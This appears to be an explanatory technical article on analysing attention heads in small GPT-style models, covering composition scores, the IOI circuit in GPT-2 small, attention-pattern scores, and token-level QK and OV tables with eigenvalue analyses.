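# Finding out what attention heads with high incoming composition weights do in small GPT-style language models

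## Attention heads, composition, and what a claim about a head's role must say

A transformer language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In most transformers, each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what such components compute. Heads in later layers use the output of heads in earlier layers. Each head consists of a few fixed matrices, so a researcher can estimate how strongly one head feeds another without running the model. This calculation identifies heads with large incoming connections, but finding out what those heads do takes further work, most of it experimental.

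### The residual stream and a single head

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out the standard vocabulary in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. In OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019), this vector has 768 numbers. It starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and an embedding for its position. Each head and each MLP then adds its own output, and after the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into a logit (a raw score) for every token in the vocabulary. Whatever a head in layer 2 adds is still there in layer 9 unless something in between cancels it, so heads many layers apart can affect one another. A head "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to the stream by adding a vector.

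Take one head at position i, and let x_i stand for the stream there. Leaving biases aside, the head does the following:

1. It computes a query, W_Q x_i, and a key, W_K x_j, for position i and each position j before it. In GPT-2 small these have 64 numbers each.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by 8, the square root of the head's width. A softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The table of these weights for all positions is the attention pattern, A.
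3. It computes a value, W_V x_j, for each of those positions and averages the values with the weights A(i,j).
4. It multiplies the average by W_O, which maps 64 numbers back to 768, and adds the result to the stream at position i.

Queries and keys interact only through their dot product, so W_Q and W_K matter only through the product QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, called the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The score (before division by 8) is x_iᵀ QK x_j. Likewise, W_V and W_O matter only through the product OV = W_O W_V, called the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. The head's whole output at position i is the sum over j of A(i,j) OV x_j.

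Each product is a 768 × 768 table with 589,824 entries, but its rank is at most 64 because everything passes through 64 numbers. A head therefore writes into at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and its queries, keys and values each depend on at most 64. Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can easily use separate parts of the stream and never interact. This makes an unusually large connection worth investigating. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so there are 144 heads and 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other.

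### Three ways for one head to feed another

An earlier head's output can enter a later head's queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studies one case of each, and all three occur when GPT-2 small processes a sentence from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022): "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The name with the highest probability of coming next is "Mary". Below, L4H11 means head 11 of layer 4, with layers and heads numbered from 0.

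- K-composition: L4H11 attends from each token to the one before it, so at "went" it writes something about "John". L5H5 builds its keys from the stream, and its key at "went" now carries a trace of "John". At the second "John", L5H5 attends to "went".
- V-composition: at the second "John", L3H0 attends to the first "John" and adds information about where that earlier name stood. L7H9 attends from the final "to" to the second "John" and carries this information to the end of the sentence.
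- Q-composition: the stream at "to" now holds L7H9's signal about the repeated name. L9H9 forms its query there, and as a result it attends less to "John" and more to "Mary".

Q- and K-composition change where a later head attends, while V-composition changes what it moves. Suppose an earlier head a has brought OV_a x_k from position k to position j. When a later head b at position i computes its key at j, its attention score gains the term x_iᵀ QK_b OV_a x_k. If a's output is at i instead, it enters b's query, and the term is (OV_a x_k)ᵀ QK_b x_j. Each term is a single number that raises or lowers b's score for a position and leaves OV_b unchanged. V-composition doesn't affect the score but adds the term A_b(i,j) A_a(j,k) OV_b OV_a x_k to b's output, so b moves information from j that a had brought there from k.

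Elhage and colleagues call a V-composed pair a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern, the product of the two heads' patterns, and its own OV circuit, the product of their OV circuits. In their two-layer model, these virtual heads hardly affected the loss. But they can't be dismissed in general, since Wang and colleagues found that values were the most important route into L7H9 and similar heads. The usual estimates of connection strength therefore measure the three routes separately. One such estimate is the composition score, which is the size of such a matrix product relative to the sizes of its two factors. Adding up a head's scores from all earlier heads, or taking the largest of them, gives its incoming composition weight, with one figure each for queries, keys and values.

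Layer normalisation complicates all of this. Before a layer reads the stream, GPT-2 subtracts the vector's mean, divides by a measure of its spread, then multiplies and shifts each entry by learned amounts. Elhage and colleagues observe that every step except the division is fixed and can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices. The division scales the whole vector by one number, which varies across positions and layers and depends on everything in the stream at that point. A head's contribution keeps its direction but counts for less where other components have written a great deal. The linear formulas are therefore correct up to a factor that one cannot compute from the weights alone, and comparisons between paths through different layers are rough.

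One remedy is to remove LayerNorm. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) did this for every GPT-2 model in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, with a small loss of accuracy (cross-entropy loss rose by 0.03 for GPT-2 XL, the largest), and released the altered models. These suit weight analysis better than the originals, but they are different models, so a head's role in one needs checking in the other.

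### The models, and what their MLPs leave out

Two-layer transformers without MLPs are the simplest models in which composition can occur. Elhage and colleagues trained theirs mostly with 12 heads of width 64 per layer. The logits of such a model can be written as a sum over every path from input to output, and only composition distinguishes it from a one-layer model with extra heads. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) uses a public model of this type that includes layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues' models add position information only when computing queries and keys, so the residual stream starts without any. GPT-2 small adds position embeddings to the stream itself, where heads can read them and pass the information on.

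*Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of models that share their architecture and the order of their training data across sizes. One of them, Pythia-160M, is useful for checking whether results from GPT-2 hold in another model. In experiments on it, Merullo and colleagues found a pair of heads, L6H6 and L9H5, that works much like L7H9 and L9H9 above. But Pythia encodes position by rotating queries and keys, and the rotation comes between W_Q and W_K, so there is no single fixed QK matrix. Merullo and colleagues say this is why they cannot calculate Q- and K-composition scores for such models.

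Small models are useful to study partly because one can quickly compute every pairwise product in them. People have also studied GPT-2 small so thoroughly that a new method can be tested on connections already established by other means. However, findings from small models may not transfer to larger ones. When Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, they again found that only a few heads affected the logits directly, but not all of those heads attended to the names. Yamagiwa and colleagues add that in many recent large models several heads share keys and values, which is a problem for any method that assumes separate matrices for each head.

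Leaving out the MLPs is a more serious gap. They hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and because they are nonlinear, we cannot multiply weights straight through them as we can with heads. If head a affects head b through an MLP, the product of the two heads' matrices does not include that effect. Wang and colleagues tested how much the MLPs matter on sentences like the one about Mary and John. On average, GPT-2 small gives the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one. Replacing the output of any single MLP after the first with an average did little harm, but replacing the outputs of all those MLPs together took the difference to −1.1. A similar replacement of the first MLP alone had about the same effect. An account that covers only heads can therefore be correct about how information moves between positions and still omit computation that the model needs.

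### The IOI task and its head classes

The Mary and John sentence belongs to the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Wang and colleagues built the sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 one-token first names, with the two names in either order. The model has to predict the name of the person who receives the object (IO), not the name of the subject (S), which occurs twice. S1 and S2 are the first and second occurrences of the subject's name, and END is the last token of the prompt. The main measure is the logit difference, the logit of IO minus that of S. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small ranked IO above S 99.3% of the time, but gave IO a mean probability of only 49%, because many words other than names can also come next.

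Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They replaced what one head sends to a chosen later component and measured how the logit difference changed. They identified 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What they do on IOI sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | Write information about S1 at the token after it |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At S2, attend to S1 and write its position |
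| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | At S2, attend to the token after S1; later heads use the output as a pointer to S1 |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | At END, attend to S2 and turn the name movers' attention away from S |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | At END, attend to IO and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | At END, attend to names and lower their logits |
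| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

Later researchers use these classes to check methods for ranking connections, since a good method should pick out heads that Wang and colleagues found by experiment. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task, partly because there is existing literature to compare against. The classes are an imperfect standard, however. When every other head's output is replaced by an average, the 26 heads retain 87% of the logit difference, but a search for weaknesses found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. When Yamagiwa and colleagues recomputed the duplicate token scores, they replaced L0H10 with L0H5 in that class. A head that is missing from the table may also do something important on other kinds of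 text.

### The four parts of a role claim

A claim about a head's role should state when the head acts, where it attends, what it writes, and how this affects the model's output. For example, a claim about L9H9 could be that, at the end of an IOI sentence, it attends to the name that has occurred only once and writes a vector that raises that name's logit, which pushes the model towards "Mary" over "John".

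Wang and colleagues used separate evidence for each part of their claim about name mover heads. The test sentences set the condition under which the heads act. To show where the heads attend, they measured attention and found an average weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. To show what the heads write, they passed the residual stream at name tokens through each head's OV circuit and the unembedding. The name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To show the effect on the output, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence with other names, and the logit difference fell sharply.

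All four parts are necessary because heads can match on some and differ on the rest. L10H7 attends to names, as L9H9 does, but lowers their logits instead of raising them. On repeated sequences of random tokens, L5H5 raises the logit of the token it attends to, as a textbook induction head does, but in the IOI circuit the S-inhibition heads use its output to locate S1. The condition matters for L0H10, which attends mostly to the current token on ordinary web text but attends to an earlier token when the current one is a repeated name. "Duplicate token head" describes it only in the second situation.

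A large incoming weight does not establish any of this. It is computed from fixed matrices and has the same value for every text, so it does not show when the earlier head writes in the directions that the later head reads. It also does not show where the later head will attend. Reversing the sign of OV_a would leave the size of the product unchanged, but head a would then lower every score it used to raise. Elhage and colleagues note that large K-composition in their induction heads gave no reason to expect positive K-composition, so they had to check the sign separately. Q- and K-composition weights do not involve OV_b, so they do not show what the later head writes. A V-composition weight does involve OV_b, but it measures only how much could pass through the pair of heads, not the content.

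The effect on the output is even further removed, since it depends on everything downstream of the head. For example, Merullo and colleagues searched the weights for unknown connections into L9H9's QK circuit and found a strong one from L8H3, concentrated in a single component of L8H3's OV matrix. When they deleted that component and ran IOI sentences, L9H9's preference for IO over S1, normally about 0.7 in attention weight, changed by less than 0.01. Further tests suggested that L8H3 marks words that would plausibly continue the text, such as "pork" after "eating", but when they used the component to steer L9H9 on web text, the results varied between examples.

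## Reading the head's attention patterns

Ranking heads by incoming composition weight produces a short list but doesn't show where those heads attend. Where a head attends is the easiest part of a claim about its role to check, because the model computes every attention pattern whenever it runs. Researchers usually run the model on a few hundred passages of ordinary text, such as web pages, and on sequences in which a block of random tokens occurs twice. One head's pattern on a 200-token passage contains 20,100 attention weights, so researchers average certain entries into scores and compare the scores across all the model's heads. They then examine the individual patterns of the heads that stand out.

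### Four pattern scores

Take a block of n tokens followed by an exact copy of itself, with positions numbered from 1 to 2n. As before, A(i,j) is the weight that the head at position i gives to position j. Four scores are standard:

- Previous token: the average of A(i, i−1) over every position except the first.
- Duplicate token: the average of A(i, i−n) over the second copy. This is the attention from each repeated token to its first occurrence.
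- Induction: the average of A(i, i−n+1) over the second copy. This is the attention from each repeated token to the token after its first occurrence.
- Identity: the average of A(i,i) over every position, which is each token's attention to itself.

All four lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the block is "lamp river nine" and a head has the pattern below. Each row shows how the head divides its attention at one position.

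| | 1 lamp | 2 river | 3 nine | 4 lamp | 5 river | 6 nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 lamp | 1.00 | | | | | |
| 2 river | 0.80 | 0.20 | | | | |
| 3 nine | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | | |
| 4 lamp | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | |
| 5 river | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| 6 nine | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The induction score averages the weights from position 4 to 2, from 5 to 3 and from 6 to 4, so it is (0.70 + 0.70 + 0.80)/3 = 0.73. The duplicate token score is (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 = 0.10. The previous token score is (0.80 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05)/5 = 0.23, and the identity score is (1.00 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.00)/6 = 0.23.

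This is clearly an induction head, but the first token makes its identity and previous token scores higher than one would expect. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so that weight is always 1, and position 2 attends mostly to position 1, which happens to be its previous token. Without these two entries, the identity score falls to 0.08 and the previous token score to 0.09. In a 200-token sequence, position 1's attention to itself adds only 0.005 to the identity score, which is one reason to use long blocks.

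In ordinary text, repeats fall at irregular distances, so each passage has to be searched for them. If the token at position i also occurred at an earlier position j, then j is the duplicate target and j+1 is the induction target. Common words have many earlier occurrences, so the score depends on how the weights on their targets are combined. The induction score in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which describes an Anthropic tool for browsing attention heads, averages over all such pairs of positions. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the most recent of nine targets and none on the rest, the average is only 0.1. Summing the nine weights would give 0.9.

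*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) is a recent example of classifying heads on ordinary text. It scores 192 heads on 50 passages of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. It measures previous-token and induction scores, attention to the start token, and attention within a window of five tokens. All five induction heads are in one layer, and the previous-token heads are spread over several early layers. The paper conjectures that keys and values in this model come from one compressed vector, which makes it efficient for induction heads to share a layer. But a 64-token passage contains few repeats, and many of those are common words, so induction scores from these passages are noisier than scores from random tokens.

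### Why the test uses random tokens

Ordinary text also leaves the cause of a high induction score unclear. Suppose a passage mentions New York, and at the next "New" a head attends back to "York". The head may be attending to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Or it may attend to any earlier word that often follows "New" in English, wherever that word appears. In a repeated sequence of random tokens, word statistics don't help predict the next token, so only the first method leads to the right position. For this reason, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. The definition also requires the head to raise the logit of the token it attends to, which the attention pattern does not show.

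Yamagiwa and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 small. They drew 100 tokens at random from the first 20,000 in the vocabulary, since later ones tend to be rarer, and repeated them once. They averaged each score over 128 such sequences. These are the five highest heads on each score:

| Score | Highest heads in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Previous token | L4H11 0.988, L3H7 0.533, L6H8 0.490, L2H2 0.485, L5H6 0.422 |
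| Duplicate token | L0H5 0.703, L3H0 0.660, L0H1 0.133, L7H1 0.045, L5H10 0.042 |
| Induction | L5H1 0.936, L5H5 0.927, L6H9 0.925, L7H10 0.914, L7H2 0.849 |
| Identity | L0H3 0.966, L0H1 0.918, L1H11 0.900, L0H4 0.826, L0H5 0.639 |

A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.007 on the duplicate token and induction measures. It would score 0.02 to 0.03 on the other two, because positions near the start can attend to only a few tokens. L7H1's duplicate token score of 0.045 is several times the chance level, but still too low to call L7H1 a duplicate token head.

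No single threshold suits all four scores. A cut-off of 0.4 gives six previous-token heads and nine induction heads, while 0.5 gives two and five. Either cut-off gives two duplicate token heads and five identity heads. One therefore has to look at each score's distribution over all 144 heads to see whether there is a gap and where. The previous-token class is even less distinct on ordinary text, where 69 of the 144 heads give more attention, on average, to the previous token than to the token at any other fixed distance. Olsson and colleagues also found a continuum, though with a clear subset of heads far above chance, and the division was sharper in their small models than in their large ones.

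*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) uses a ratio instead of a raw score, dividing a head's attention to the target positions by 1/(T − k), where T is the number of tokens and k the number of targets. There are six classes: the four above, attention to the first token, and attention to the tokens two to five places back. A head goes into the class with the highest ratio, provided that ratio is at least 30. With one target, a ratio of 30 corresponds to a weight of about 0.15 on a 200-token sequence but only 0.03 on a 1,000-token one, so the test becomes more lenient as the text gets longer. The paper also reports ratios above a million for some previous-token heads. Since a weight cannot exceed 1, the formula as printed cannot give more than T − k, so the calculation presumably used another baseline, such as the weight the head actually gave to other tokens. Anyone who wants to reuse the thresholds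 would first need to find out which baseline was used.

Reading a head's scores together also helps. L0H5 has a duplicate token score of 0.703 and an identity score of 0.639. These can add up to more than 1 because the identity score averages over all 200 positions and the duplicate token score over only the second hundred. In the second copy, L0H5 has at most about 0.30 of its attention left for the current token, so to reach an average of 0.639 it must give the current token at least about 0.98 in the first copy. Both scores are consistent with L0H5 attending to tokens identical to the current one. In the first copy, the only such token is usually the current token itself.

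The scores agree only partly with the roles that Wang and colleagues found on IOI sentences. Two of their four induction heads, L5H8 and L5H9, are not among the ten heads with the highest induction scores, although the tenth scores only 0.367. L5H1, L7H10 and L7H2 all score above 0.84 but are not in the IOI circuit. Two of the name movers, L9H9 and L9H6, score 0.458 and 0.437, so from these scores alone they would be labeled weak induction heads. A high score on random tokens shows that a head can follow the induction rule, but a head with a low score may still do something similar on sentences with names.

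### Attention to the first token, and value-weighted patterns

The invented head gives most of its attention to the first token when it has nothing to copy. Many real heads do the same at most positions. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the first token sometimes gets 20% to 50% of the total attention, even when it is a meaningless start marker. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with no good match still has to attend somewhere. The first token, which researchers call an attention sink, becomes the default during training because it is always present.

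*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds a structural reason. Every later position can attend to the first token, but the first token never takes in information from the rest of the text because nothing comes before it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks are useful because they keep a model from mixing information across positions too much. In its experiments, removing the start marker at test time removed the sink if training had always put the marker first. Models trained without a marker formed a slightly weaker sink on whatever token came first.

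Test sequences for pattern scores should begin the way the training texts began, because some heads that match repeated tokens on real text get anomalously low scores on random sequences without a start marker. A separate first-token score is also useful, with position 1 left out of the other scores. A head may attend mostly to the first token at nine positions out of ten and have a clear role at the tenth, so the positions to read are those where its first-token weight drops.

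Whether the sink is really inert is open to question. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that take both images and text, cites one analysis that treats attention to the first token as an implicit "no-op" and another that finds structured, global information there which affects the output. For a single head, one can check this by taking into account how much the head would write from each position. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) does so in all its attention scores. It multiplies each weight by the length of the value vector at that position, then rescales the results to sum to 1:

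A′(i,j) = A(i,j) ‖v_j‖ / Σ_k A(i,k) ‖v_k‖

Suppose the value vector at position 1 in the table above is a tenth as long as the others. The value-weighted induction score is then 0.85 instead of 0.73, because the attention resting on the first token now gets little weight. At position 2, the raw pattern gives 0.80 to the first token, while the value-weighted pattern gives 0.71 to position 2 itself. If a head's first-token weight stays high after this correction, the head is moving something from the first token rather than resting on it.

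Value weighting can also mislead. Rescaling each row to sum to 1 hides how little a head writes at some positions. In the example, the weighted lengths at position 2 add up to only a third of those at position 4, so it is safer to keep the totals as well. GPT-2 also adds a fixed bias vector to every value. Because the attention weights sum to 1, this vector reaches the output in full wherever the head attends, so one should subtract it before measuring lengths. Finally, W_O can shrink a long value vector or stretch a short one. To select pairs of positions for closer study, Luger and colleagues use the length of what the head writes, A(i,j) ‖OV x_j‖, which avoids both this problem and the rescaling.

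### Heads driven by position

Two heads can produce the same previous-token pattern through different mechanisms. This matters to anyone who chose a head for its incoming connections, because one mechanism may depend on other previous-token heads while another does not.

In GPT-2 small, L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 can find the previous token without a distinct position embedding for each position. The model has 1,024 learned position embeddings, which lie along a helix, so a head could in principle find the previous token by matching each position with its neighbour on the helix. Averaging the embeddings in groups of ten makes ten neighbouring positions start out with the same one, yet the three heads still attend to the previous token and the model's predictions hardly change. The model must therefore have another source of information about position. A likely source is the rule that tokens can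 attend only backwards, because when a head in an early layer averages over everything so far, its output differs from one position to the next.

L2H2 uses such information indirectly. Among nearby tokens, its raw scores are higher for later positions, and the model blocks attention to anything after the current token. The current token would therefore score highest, but L2H2 also gives low scores to tokens that match the current one, which leaves the previous token with the highest score. Its pattern is rather messy as a result. L4H11's pattern is much cleaner, and its raw scores peak at the previous token. It seems to combine the signals of about six earlier previous-token heads, including L2H2. Blurring the position information in the residual stream just before each of these heads degrades L2H2's pattern badly and L4H11's very little. The evidence for this account comes largely from individual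 prompts, but the account fits the heads' scores, which are 0.988 for L4H11 and 0.485 for L2H2.

A prompt of one token repeated many times is a simple test for position-driven heads. Every position has the same token embedding, so any structure in the attention pattern must come from position. A head that depends only on position should also have the same pattern on random tokens as on ordinary text. L4H11 does not quite pass, because it works less well when two identical tokens are adjacent.

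Once the previous-token heads are known, their scores can help to interpret a later head's incoming key connections. Olsson and colleagues calculate the following for a later head b:

1. Measure each earlier head's average attention to the previous token on an example text.
2. For each earlier head a, compute W_Eᵀ QK_b OV_a W_E, where W_E is the token embedding matrix. This gives b's preference for each pairing of a current token with a token that a has copied forward.
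3. Add up these matrices, weighting each by the score from step 1.
4. Take the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues.

A large positive trace means that b tends to attend to positions where the preceding token matches the current one. In small attention-only models, the trace correlated well with the induction score on random tokens. Unlike a composition score, the trace has a sign, so it can distinguish a head that attends more to such positions from one that attends less to them.

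### Heads that the standard scores miss

The four scores measure only four fixed relations between positions. None of GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads ranks in the top ten on any of them, even though L8H10, one of these heads, is among the five heads with the strongest incoming query connections by the projection kernel, Yamagiwa and colleagues' measure of how far two heads' weights use the same directions in the residual stream. On IOI sentences, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second mention of the subject, which is neither the previous token nor a copy of the current one, so no standard score would detect this pattern.

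Luger and colleagues give a subtler case from Claude Haiku 3.5, a far larger model. One of its heads does ordinary induction. For example, at "'m" in "I'm", it attends to the token after an earlier "I'm". But in one poem its largest attention weight was from "gleam", a word that had not occurred before, to the line break after "dream".

To find out why, they split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the residual stream that correspond to recognisable properties. The largest contribution paired an "ea" sound at the end of a line, on the query side, with a line break after an "ee" sound, on the key side. The head then raised the logit of a line break. Like a literal induction head, it copies the token it attends to, but it matches sounds instead of tokens. The induction score counts only pairs where the token itself recurs, so it excludes the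 rhyme. Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers also match translations, antonyms and kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

They found the rhyme by looking at the text where the head's attention was strongest, which is a sensible next step for any head with no high score. If the examples suggest a rule, one can write a new score for it. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* does this for words of several tokens, such as "windowpane". Some heads attend to the next token to be copied, and the usual induction score finds them. Others attend to the last token of the next word, and the paper measures these with a separate score for attention to the end of a word. This approach works only if one can see a rule in the examples, and Luger and colleagues report that patterns in middle layers are typically harder to read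 than those in early layers.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in language processing have argued for years about whether attention weights explain what a model does. Yamagiwa and colleagues note this dispute in a short review, adding that people have shown they can deliberately manipulate such explanations. Critics argue that if very different weights would have led to the same prediction, the actual weights cannot be the reason for it. Others reply that the actual weights may still have contributed to the prediction, even if different weights would have produced it too. The disagreement largely depends on whether an explanation has to account for the output uniquely or only has to describe correctly one step in producing it.

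The second standard applies to a single head, and an attention pattern meets it because A(i,j) is exactly the factor by which the head multiplies the value from position j. But the residual stream at j contains more than the token there. Luger and colleagues describe a head for place names that attends to an unrelated "a" because an earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position. A reader could not guess this from the tokens alone. Such cases are to be expected for a head with large incoming key or value weights, since earlier heads are changing what it reads.

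A pattern also doesn't show what the head writes or whether the model needs it. L10H7 has an induction score of 0.367, the tenth highest in GPT-2 small, but it lowers the logits of names it attends to on IOI sentences. Yamagiwa and colleagues also point to earlier work in which many heads were redundant and could be removed with little harm, though these heads may well have had tidy patterns.

To test how much of a head's contribution a described pattern accounts for, one can replace the head's real attention pattern with an idealised one. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research did this in two-layer models, in a replication published with Olsson and colleagues' article. For the previous-token head, exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference that removing the head would cause. For the induction head, a rule of attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered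 only about 65%.

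## Testing the head on chosen inputs

An attention pattern shows where a head attended in a particular text, but several rules could have produced the same pattern. A researcher can tell these rules apart by choosing the head's inputs. The method that takes the least computation is to pass every token in the vocabulary through the head's matrices and list the results, without running the model. The researcher can then test whatever the lists suggest on sentences that differ in a single word.

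### Token tables

Let W_E be the embedding matrix, with one column of 768 numbers per token, and W_U the unembedding. Two products describe a head in terms of tokens:

- W_Eᵀ QK W_E has an entry for each current token s and each earlier token t. The entry is the score, before division by 8, that s gives to t.
- W_U OV W_E has an entry for each output token u and each source token t. The entry is the change in u's logit when the head puts all its attention on t.

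With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but one can compute a single row or column at a time. Sorting the QK row for "red" shows which tokens "red" would attend to most. Scores from different rows are not comparable, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores within a row. Adding 5 to every score in the row for "red" would leave its attention unchanged.

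Elhage and colleagues read the two tables together. In their one-layer models, some heads help complete words that the tokenizer splits. " Ralph" with a space in front is one token, but "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". At "R", the head attends back to " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph". The tables can also be used to predict mistakes. If one head helps to complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", its QK circuit links "keep" to "in" and "at", and its OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". The head has no link between "in" and "mind", so it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

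### Eigenvalues as a measure of copying

Many heads raise the logit of whatever token they attend to. Elhage and colleagues measure this using the eigenvalues of the OV table, M. An eigenvector of M is a weighted mixture of tokens, v, for which Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. Attending to the mixture raises the logits of that same mixture if λ is positive and lowers them if λ is negative. The usual single-number summary is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio runs from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 for a random matrix.

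These are three invented heads in a model with only two tokens:

| Head | Effect of attending to "cat" | Effect of attending to "dog" | Eigenvalues | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | cat +2, dog +1 | cat +1, dog +2 | 3 and 1 | 1 |
| Swaps | cat +1, dog +2 | cat +2, dog +1 | 3 and −1 | 0.5 |
| Always raises "cat" | cat +4, dog −2 | cat +3, dog −1 | 2 and 1 | 1 |

The measure separates copying from swapping, but it gives a perfect score to a head that raises "cat" and lowers "dog" wherever it attends. Elhage and colleagues warn of such cases, which can arise when eigenvectors are not at right angles. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the table's diagonal entries, here 4 − 1 = 3, so a large positive effect for one token can outweigh a negative effect for another. Counting the tokens that raise their own logit more than any other token's is therefore a useful check. The count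 is two out of two for the copying head, none for the swapping head and one for the head that always raises "cat".

The calculation is fast because AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so the 64 × 64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O can replace the full table W_U W_O W_V W_E. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads showed significant copying by this measure, which agreed with Elhage and colleagues' inspection of the tables. The eigenvalues can also reflect looser kinds of copying. In slightly larger models, some heads pass on gender, number or tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. When such a head attends to any member of a group of tokens, it raises the logits of the whole group.

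The same measure, applied to a QK table, shows whether tokens tend to attend to tokens like themselves. For induction heads, the table has to include the previous-token head that supplies their keys. With that head included, all the induction heads in the two-layer model scored near the maximum for both matching and copying.

### L1H5, a head that token tables describe well

In GPT-2 small, L1H5 attends from a word to other words of the same kind, such as from "cat" to "dog" and "horse", or from "Monday" to "Tuesday" and "Friday". It does not attend to other copies of the same word, which is odd because a word's embedding is more similar to itself than to any other word's. If the text contains no related word, the head attends to the start marker.

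A prompt of shuffled words from several categories, such as "blue sad cat purple purple 24 blue cat", gives the head many chances to act. At each position, the proposed rule predicts which tokens should receive attention. If P is the total weight on those tokens, the average of −log P over all positions measures how badly the head fits the rule. L1H5 is the only head in the model with a low score.

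The next step is to find out what the head reads. Four components come before it: the token embeddings, the position embeddings, the layer 0 heads and the first MLP. Replacing the position embeddings or the output of the layer 0 heads with an average hardly changes the score. Replacing the token embeddings or the MLP's output makes it much worse. For this behaviour, then, L1H5's input at a token t is approximately

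e_t = W_E(t) + MLP0(W_E(t)),

where W_E(t) is the token's embedding and MLP0 is the first MLP. This depends on nothing but the token, so e_sᵀ QK e_t gives a table for the whole vocabulary. Scores in this table are high within a category and low on the diagonal. The tokens that "red" attends to most are versions of "green", "blue", "yellow" and "white", with no "Red" or "RED" among them. A clustering algorithm applied to the scores of about 3,000 common English tokens also finds coherent groups of related words.

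Negative eigenvalues can explain why a word avoids itself. Any QK matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and a part that contributes nothing to a vector's score with itself. In L1H5, the symmetric part alone reproduces the behaviour. With eigenvectors p_k and eigenvalues λ_k, the score it gives to a pair of vectors x and y is

Σ_k λ_k (p_k·x)(p_k·y).

Suppose one eigenvector stands for "animal", with eigenvalue 2, and another distinguishes cats from dogs, with eigenvalue −1. Let "cat" be (1, 1) and "dog" be (1, −1) along these two directions. Then "cat" scores 2 + 1 = 3 with "dog", 2 − 1 = 1 with itself, and 0 with a word with neither component.

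Of the 64 eigenvalues reported for L1H5, 33 are negative. That count is weak evidence, since about half the eigenvalues of a random matrix would also be negative. Changing the negative eigenvalues is a better test. Setting them to zero, or reversing their sign at half strength, raises the scores on the diagonal and leaves the categories intact. But this test changes the token table, not the running model, and none of these steps shows what L1H5 writes after attending to a related word.

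### Heads that read mostly what earlier heads wrote

The token table for L1H5 can be trusted only because the earlier heads turned out not to matter, and they probably do matter for a head with large incoming weights. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small reads the sum of 119 vectors: two embeddings, the outputs of 108 heads and the outputs of nine MLPs. Each vector can enter both the query and the key, so an attention score is the sum of 119 × 119 = 14,161 terms, and the QK token table covers only one of them. On IOI sentences, L9H9's query depends on a signal from L7H9 about which name is repeated. Passing tokens through L9H9's QK circuit cannot reveal this dependence, because no token's embedding represents "the repeated name".

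If one earlier head supplies most of the input, one can include its OV circuit in the product, as Elhage and colleagues did for induction heads. Otherwise, the remedy is to use real inputs in place of embeddings:

1. Run the model on a set of texts and save the vector that the head reads at each position, after layer normalisation. Save the output of every earlier component too.
2. Select pairs of positions i and j where the head moves a lot, for instance where A(i,j) ‖OV x_j‖ is large.
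3. For each pair, split the attention score into contributions from earlier components. If head a wrote u at position i and head c wrote w at position j, their joint contribution is uᵀ QK w, rescaled for layer normalisation.
4. Multiply OV x_j by the unembedding to see which logits the head would raise.

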